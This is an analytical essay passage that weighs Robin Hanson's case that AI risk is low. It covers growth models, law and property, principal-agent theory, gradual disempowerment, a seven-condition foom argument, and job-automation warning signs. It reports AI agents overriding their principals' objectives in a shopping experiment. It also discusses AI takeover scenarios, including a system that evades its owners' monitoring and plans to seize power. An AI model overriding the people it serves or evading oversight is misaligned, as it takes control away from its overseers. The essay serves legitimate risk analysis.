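A small difference in returns would quickly leave wealthy humans owning only a small share of the economy. Suppose the economy doubles every 30 days, while human investments, after living costs and losses from bad advice, double every 33. The human share of all wealth then halves about every 11 months, and after ten years it is roughly a two-thousandth of its original size. Each person would still be vastly richer than before. The arrangement works as long as people's safety depends on how much wealth they have rather than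 on their share of the total.

### Growth held back by weak links

The economist Charles Jones, who took leave from Stanford in June 2026 to work at Anthropic, expects much slower change. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepts that machines may eventually do every task a person can. He thinks growth per person could then rise above the 2% a year the United States has averaged for 150 years, but that "weak links" would delay this. Production requires many tasks, and those that still depend on slow human work slow down the rest. A desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but the owner is not 100 million times more productive.

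In Jones's simplest example, tasks are poor substitutes for one another (the elasticity of substitution is one half). If machines do tasks worth a share *s* of the economy infinitely well, output rises to *1/(1 − s)* times its old level. Software is about 2% of output, so infinite software would make us only 2% richer, as Jones said in slides for a May 2026 talk. By the same formula, perfectly automating half the economy doubles output and perfectly automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred, so most of the gain comes as automation nears completion.

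*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the same process more fully. In an early version, output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. The fastest scenario reaches growth of 13% a year by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) by Bayesian Investor, who forecasts at least 30%. At 13% a year, an economy doubles in a little under six years, which is about the doubling time in Hanson's model for the industrial economy before any new growth mode begins.

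Much of the gap between Hanson and Jones comes from their different assumptions about what replaces human workers. An em can do whatever the scanned person could do, so cheap ems would remove most weak links at about the same time. In Jones's model, machines take over tasks one after another. Hanson describes ordinary software in much the same way. He told Voices in AI that automation has displaced workers at a fairly steady rate because the point at which it becomes profitable differs enormously from job to job. The AI systems of 2026 are software, not ems, so Jones's model is the better guide to the next decade or two. Hanson's scenario of 64-fold growth in a year requires machines that can replace people at nearly everything, including physical work.

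Slower growth is not necessarily safer. In the working-paper version, Jones notes that weak links may make the risks arrive sooner even as they delay the benefits, because breaking a single link can do great damage. An AI that is superhuman only at software could still help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Law, property and rival firms

Humans would seem an easy target as a retired minority that owns a great deal and cannot defend it. Hanson's answer dates back to *Prefer law to values*, a 2009 Overcoming Bias post that asks readers to imagine they must leave their country and choose another to retire in. They would look for low prices, people they like, and safety from theft and violence, and would hardly bother with surveys of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks people should judge future robots the same way. Humans could live comfortably among robots,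 whatever the robots want, if the robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves.

This makes shared institutions very important. Hanson told Shapira that one of the biggest risks is that people will create separate legal, financial and political systems for AIs, because the AIs would then have less reason to avoid disrupting ours.

Shapira answered with the example of a grandfather's Jewish family in Poland. Hanson conceded that laws can change suddenly and said that someone retiring abroad, unlike a tourist, has to judge the rule of law over the long term. But Shapira meant Poland to stand for the whole world, so there was nowhere else to go. The example shows that Hanson's argument lacks a reason for the strong to keep upholding the law for people they could easily rob.

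*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post by someone who came partly round to Hanson's view, argues that an AI gains by taking a human's property if it can use the property so much better that the gain exceeds the cost of the theft. As fast growth shrinks humans' share of wealth, there is less to gain from robbing them, but they also have less with which to make robbery costly. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recalls that most horses could not earn their keep once machines replaced them. His hope for humans depends on their owning property, which horses did not.

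Present law doesn't give AIs much of a stake in the system either. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the *Virginia Law Review*, use game theory to argue that current law traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling or destroying the other first, even though conflict harms both. They propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property, so that both sides have something to lose. Their argument supports Hanson's preference for shared law, but it also means the protection he relies on does not yet exist.

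Hanson also argues that people already live alongside far more capable agents in large organisations, which Hanson's 2023 post calls "super-intelligences" compared with any individual. Their leaders take some of the value, but competition keeps the loss tolerable. People who are culturally distant from the leaders, such as the poor, tend to lose more, and humans would be very distant from AIs. Hanson therefore supposes that the losses might double or quadruple, and thinks people could live with that. For example, if imperfect control now cost owners 5% of what a firm produces, a fourfold rise would bring the loss to 20%, but of a vastly larger total. Occasionally an AI would stage the equivalent of a coup within a venture, but each venture would be a small part of the world.

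Shapira considers corporations only "mildly" superintelligent, because their employees' brains limit how well they can think. Unlike an AI that can copy itself, a company also needs its staff's cooperation to commit a crime. Hanson replied that a single such AI might be dangerous, but that billions of AIs with similar abilities would restrain one another. But rivals can restrain one another without protecting third parties. The European powers of the 1880s, for example, competed fiercely and still agreed on rules for dividing up Africa.

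### Would cleverer agents serve people worse?

In 2019, Paul Christiano described a slower failure than the takeover he warns of earlier in this report. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, but these only approximate what people want. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security. Systems that seek influence would tend to gain it, until many failed at once and people could not recover.

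In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) replied that economists have long studied this as the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests. An agent who knows things the employer doesn't can extract extra pay, called agency rents. Hanson expects these rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so if AIs did twice as much for us, we would lose about twice as much to imperfect service and still be better off. Christiano's scenario requires the losses to grow so much faster than the gains that better agents leave everyone worse off.

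Hanson knew of nothing in the economics literature to show that cleverer agents do a worse job for the people who hire them. Economists have found that agency problems get harder when actions are hidden, results are noisy, or agents can easily coordinate. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely clever, and the losses from agency problems are still modest. Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom, and doubts that the child would do better with stupider ones.

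Edward V of England was twelve when his capable uncle, the Lord Protector, took his throne in 1483. The history of child monarchs suggests that how they fare depends heavily on who can stop the regent. Standard agency models mostly assume that someone can stop the agent. The agent may shirk or conceal things, but cannot seize the court that enforces the contract.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reviewed that literature and concluded that its findings do not transfer easily to AI. The models rarely include an agent smarter than its principal, and small changes in their assumptions can change the results. Agency rents also measure only part of what people fear from AI. Carlier and Davidson still think these models could help, since rents are one way AIs might accumulate wealth and influence. Their review does not support Christiano's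 prediction, but it weakens Hanson's use of the literature. If economists have rarely modelled agents smarter than their principals, their failure to find a disaster is only weak evidence against one.

Later work has started to fill the gap. In a 2023 experiment summarised in a comment on Hanson's post, S. Phelps and R. Ranson gave a simple online shopping task to agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two early OpenAI models. Agents built on both models sometimes overrode the objectives of the person they were acting for. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies agency theory and law to current systems that browse and carry out tasks on their own. Kolt finds the framework useful for describing the problems but warns that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, may work poorly on agents that act very fast and whose decisions people can't interpret. Hanson's claim that competition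 and oversight will hold losses to a tolerable multiple depends on those remedies.

### Losing power slowly

Christiano's scenario ends in a breakdown, but Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could permanently lose their influence without a breakdown or any AI plotting against them. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AIs take over these roles, institutions can neglect human interests with little consequence to themselves, and those that hold back from using AI fall behind their competitors. These effects reinforce one another because economic power shapes politics and culture, which shape the rules of the economy.

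In this argument, most of what Hanson predicts happens. Growth is gradual compared with foom, no single project wins, and humans own property and live under law. But the argument is that law and property are products of human bargaining power, so they should weaken when people no longer have much to offer. Voters who pay no tax on wages, cannot usefully strike and are not needed as soldiers have only their votes as leverage, and the officials who count those votes may be AIs.

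Hanson accepts that humans will stop running things, and does not regard that alone as a disaster. His case for a comfortable retirement depends on the narrower claim that property rights can outlast the power of the people who hold them. This sometimes happens. Pensioners in rich countries keep their savings long after they stop working, though they also vote, and their children expect to grow old under the same rules. AIs would lack that last reason to protect human savings, because they would not expect to become human. Hanson told Voices in AI that people should arrange insurance early, as one buys flood insurance before the rain, but the policy would pay out only if the courts of an AI-run economy still enforced it.

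## The 2022 to 2024 argument for a risk below one percent

In June 2022 Hanson complained that discussion of AI risk had grown enormously, but nobody involved had engaged with him for years. His post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* starts from the future he thinks people should expect by default, in which AI spreads much as energy and transport did. Many suppliers compete at similar prices, abilities rise gradually, and people fix most problems as they come up. AIs gradually take over roles that humans fill now, such as employer, landlord or soldier. Competition limits the harm they can do in each role, because tenants can move and armies face rival armies.

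If a taxi firm's AI scheduler stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran the whole firm, or an army, could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. Hanson compares this to the coups that human managers and generals already sometimes attempt. He thinks outsiders have little to fear from someone else's coup, and that liability insurance can cover cases where an AI does endanger them, such as when it loses control of a car.

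This is convincing for taxis but not for armies. When plotters detained Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, he lost contact with the Soviet nuclear command system, and people in many other countries had reason to care. Insurance also requires a surviving claimant and an insurer able to pay. Hanson's comparison therefore works only if each loss of control is small relative to the rest of the world, which believers in foom deny. He is puzzled that so many AI risk experts reject Yudkowsky's extreme scenario but still consider early work on control urgent.

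### Seven conditions for a catastrophe

In March 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed many people, Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that foom would require one venture to keep its key innovation from all the others while its AI grew. The AI would also have to manage its own "now-enormous internal coordination problems", a kind of problem that large organisations find hard.

Hanson took the case to podcasts that spring. One was Bankless' *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023), a sequel to the show's interview with Yudkowsky. By the July 2024 debate with Shapira, the argument came down to seven conditions, which Shapira summarised as follows:

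1. A weak system rapidly improves itself by many orders of magnitude.
2. Its owners fail to monitor and stop it.
3. Its abilities improve across a broad range of areas.
4. It has goals and plans and acts on them.
5. It does not obey its makers.
6. Its values change from those its makers gave it.
7. No other AIs notice its grab for power and effectively oppose it.

Hanson said that each condition was "kind of unlikely" and that the combination was therefore very unlikely, but he didn't give a probability for each one. Shapira used 50% for each as an illustration. If the conditions are independent, the chance of all seven is then 0.5 to the seventh power, or about 0.8%. This result is very sensitive to the probability chosen for each condition.

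| Chance of each condition, if independent | Chance of all seven |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.16% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 2.8% |
| 70% | 8.2% |
| 80% | 21% |

Shapira objected that the conditions are not independent. The correct calculation multiplies the chances of each condition given that the earlier ones hold. Suppose the first stays at 50%, but each of the other six is 80% likely once the earlier ones hold. The product is 0.5 × 0.8⁶, or about 13%, more than sixteen times as high as when all seven are set at 50%.

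Shapira also called the long list a known trick, because someone could make safety look unlikely by listing everything that has to go right. This objection is less persuasive, because a catastrophe of the kind Hanson describes needs all its conditions to hold, while either good laboratory security or a timely halt by regulators might be enough to prevent it. Hanson replied that if Shapira thought the conditions were correlated, he would have to name an underlying event that caused them all.

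The first condition is the obvious explanation, but it can't account for the owners' failure to notice the AI's early growth. A system that has improved itself by many orders of magnitude is more likely to have broad abilities, evade monitoring and overpower its rivals, but it is extremely intelligent only after it has pulled ahead. A comment on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, apparently by Hanson, had pointed out this gap the year before.

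Another commenter replied that owners could miss the danger for ordinary reasons. Developers had no good measure of the qualities that make a model dangerous, the commenter said, and their training systems would not automatically stop a run that went too far. Even if a run stopped, the model might look fine in tests and managers might decide to continue. The apparent Hanson answered that firms track their revenue closely and would investigate if unhappy customers began to leave. But an AI that planned to seize power would have no reason to upset customers first.

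Conditions four to six also overlap. An AI that acts on its own goals, and whose goals have moved far from its makers', has already almost stopped obeying those makers, so multiplying by a separate 50% for disobedience counts much of the same doubt twice. And the sixth condition isn't strictly necessary, because an AI whose training never gave it the intended values could be dangerous without its values changing. This is the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most.

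Some of the conditions have also become easier to meet. In March 2023 Hanson could fairly say that chatbots were very unlike a self-improving, broadly capable agent with hidden intentions. The leading models of 2026 have broad abilities and carry out long tasks on their own, though mostly toward goals that people give them. If the third and fourth conditions now count as certain and the other five stay at 50%, the combined probability rises to about 3%.

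The first condition matters most, and here Hanson and Shapira disagreed about what intelligence is. Shapira thinks a mind's power to reach whatever goal it is given can be improved separately from everything else, as engineers improved the speed of transport. He expects machines to go far beyond the human level within years or a few decades. Hanson asked why this power was not just a summary of everything an economy can do. Faster transport doesn't make it much easier to invent still faster transport, and he saw no reason why gains in one measure of mental ability should make further gains easier. In the 2022 post, he had similarly doubted that "betterness" has a simple essence that one team could discover.

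Hanson thinks growth depends on both inventing things and spreading them, and that the spreading usually matters more. Shapira later drew the opposite lesson, arguing that a discovery that takes years to spread among people could pass from one part of a giant AI to another in under a millisecond. That would remove the main delay in Hanson's account of growth, at least for discoveries that need no factories or experiments.

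Even if Hanson is right about the probabilities of all seven conditions, their product is the probability of only one scenario, so it does not limit the total risk from AI. The outcome Shapira fears does not depend on the speed of growth, and would be just as bad if machines took decades to outmanoeuvre people. The list also leaves out a war between states armed with AI, a revolution by many AIs acting together, and the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If those other routes had a combined chance of 5% and were independent of foom, a 0.8% chance of foom would bring the total to almost 6%.

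### Why he would wait

Hanson's advice does not depend on the exact product. He thinks people should do most of the work on controlling AI later, when they can examine the systems that cause trouble. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he asks what people in the year 1000 could usefully have done about nuclear war or social media addiction. Engineers study failures that have never happened, but they need a design to work from. They can use a nuclear plant's plans to work out what would happen if a particular pipe burst or strut broke, but nobody can do this for a machine described only as very clever.

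Waiting also has a financial advantage, because money invested now will pay for more research later. Hanson still wanted some people to work on the problem. He thought perhaps a hundred, or even ten, could think about it in general terms and watch for when others should join them. He was more worried about how much attention AI risk took from other possible futures, and about the danger that decades of false alarms would lead the public to ignore a real one.

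The strength of this advice depends on how suddenly AI might arrive. Hanson illustrated this by supposing that human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it could come from one major discovery at any time, the chance is about half a percent each year, which he agreed would be enough to justify starting now. If it needs many small advances, it might come 10% sooner or later than expected, so the chance that it comes next year is close to zero.

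The second calculation holds only if human-level AI is roughly two centuries away. If it is fifteen years away, gradual progress will produce it just as surely as a sudden discovery would, and people who waited will have lost most of the time they had to prepare. Hanson's confidence therefore depends on his timelines as well as on his view that progress is gradual.

Hanson also opposes slowing AI down in the meantime because he thinks progress is fragile, whereas people who want a pause often assume that the world would make the same progress later. In the March 2023 post he argues that regulation inspired by nuclear nightmares has kept nuclear power from most of its potential for seventy years. He compares the case for slowing AI to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. Shapira replied that the chance isn't tiny, citing a survey in which more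 than a third of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more.

### His timelines and a reported bet

Surveys of AI researchers before 2019 typically gave 40 or 50 years until machines could do everything people can, but about twice as long until most people would lose their jobs. Since the two events should come close together, Hanson concluded that people are overconfident when they think about a distant future in general terms. He preferred to ask veterans how far their own specialities had come in twenty years, because they remember the obstacles that remain. In 2012 this method led him to estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away, and he still held that view in 2019.

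Hanson added that he would be very surprised to find anyone with broad experience of AI who thought the goal was close. Several such people now think it is, including Christiano. Hanson's method works only while the field progresses in the same way as before, a weakness he mentioned himself. Deep learning changed how the field progressed. A single method began to make progress on problems that had held up many specialities separately, so the past pace of each speciality was a poor guide to its future pace.

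In the 2024 debate, Hanson still thought it "not at all crazy" that people would be better than machines at some jobs in 2100. He measures progress by the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people. His forecast has not yet failed by that measure, because people still do most jobs, but it looks much worse as a forecast of what AI would be able to do.

According to second-hand accounts, Hanson also bet that GPT-type models would not earn $1 billion by 2025. OpenAI's revenue was $13.1 billion in 2025, according to a comment on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* that cites CNBC. Hanson lost by a factor of about thirteen if the bet was about revenue and ran to the end of that year, but he may well have won if it was about profit. Either way, he seems to have badly underestimated how many people would pay for language models, which matters because supplier revenue is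 one of the signs he says he watches.

### The warning signs in 2026

Shapira asked Hanson what would make him worry about rapid extinction. Hanson said it was mainly the automation of jobs. If machines began to take over tasks substantially faster, the firms that supply the machines and their infrastructure would also earn much more. Hanson would then look closely at where this was happening and how fast it was accelerating.

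Hanson had already tried to measure the trend using O*NET, a US government database that divides the economy into about 800 kinds of job. For twenty years, people have rated each job on a scale of one to five for how automated it is. Hanson told AI Impacts that about 25 fairly mundane features of a job predict half the variation in those ratings. The pattern had hardly changed over the two decades, and when a job became more automated, its wages and number of workers changed little.

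By early 2026, supplier revenue had clearly departed from its earlier trend. The comment that cites CNBC also gives OpenAI's annualized revenue as $20 billion at the end of 2025 and $25 billion by February 2026, a 25% rise in about two months. The larger figure is still less than 0.1% of US output.

The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* cites a Stanford study that found a 13% decline in the early-career jobs most exposed to AI. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) reports that the payments company Block announced it would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000, saying that AI tools let it manage with fewer people. But companies also cut staff for other reasons, and a company that blames AI may hope to impress investors.

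Broader figures give less support for a sudden change. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), who found that unemployment rose less in the occupations most exposed to AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so AI is unlikely to have started the decline.

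A jump should appear first in programming. Jones thinks it is already clear that AI makes software engineers more productive, which is the usual first step in scenarios of much faster growth. But weak links elsewhere could delay the effect on the whole economy for decades. By Hanson's own test, the evidence in 2026 justifies the closer look he promised, because revenue has jumped and programmers have become more productive, although there is no clear break in employment.

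The test may not give enough warning. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* points out that employment may not fall steadily as automation increases. Earlier machines took over only some human skills, and workers moved to jobs that used the others. If AI eventually leaves no such jobs, employment could stay high until late in the process and then drop fast. Hanson avoids part of this problem by tracking tasks rather than employment. But the O*NET ratings come from occasional surveys, which could easily miss a change that took only a year.

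Jobs and revenue also measure what companies sell, and a dangerous system might appear before anyone sells it. While it was still in the laboratory, it would not show up in labour statistics, and only the developer's own monitoring could catch it. Hanson acknowledged in the 2019 interview that the automation ratings track the actual effects of AI and not its "extreme tail possibilities". The ratings don't separate AI from other automation, most of which owed nothing to AI research.
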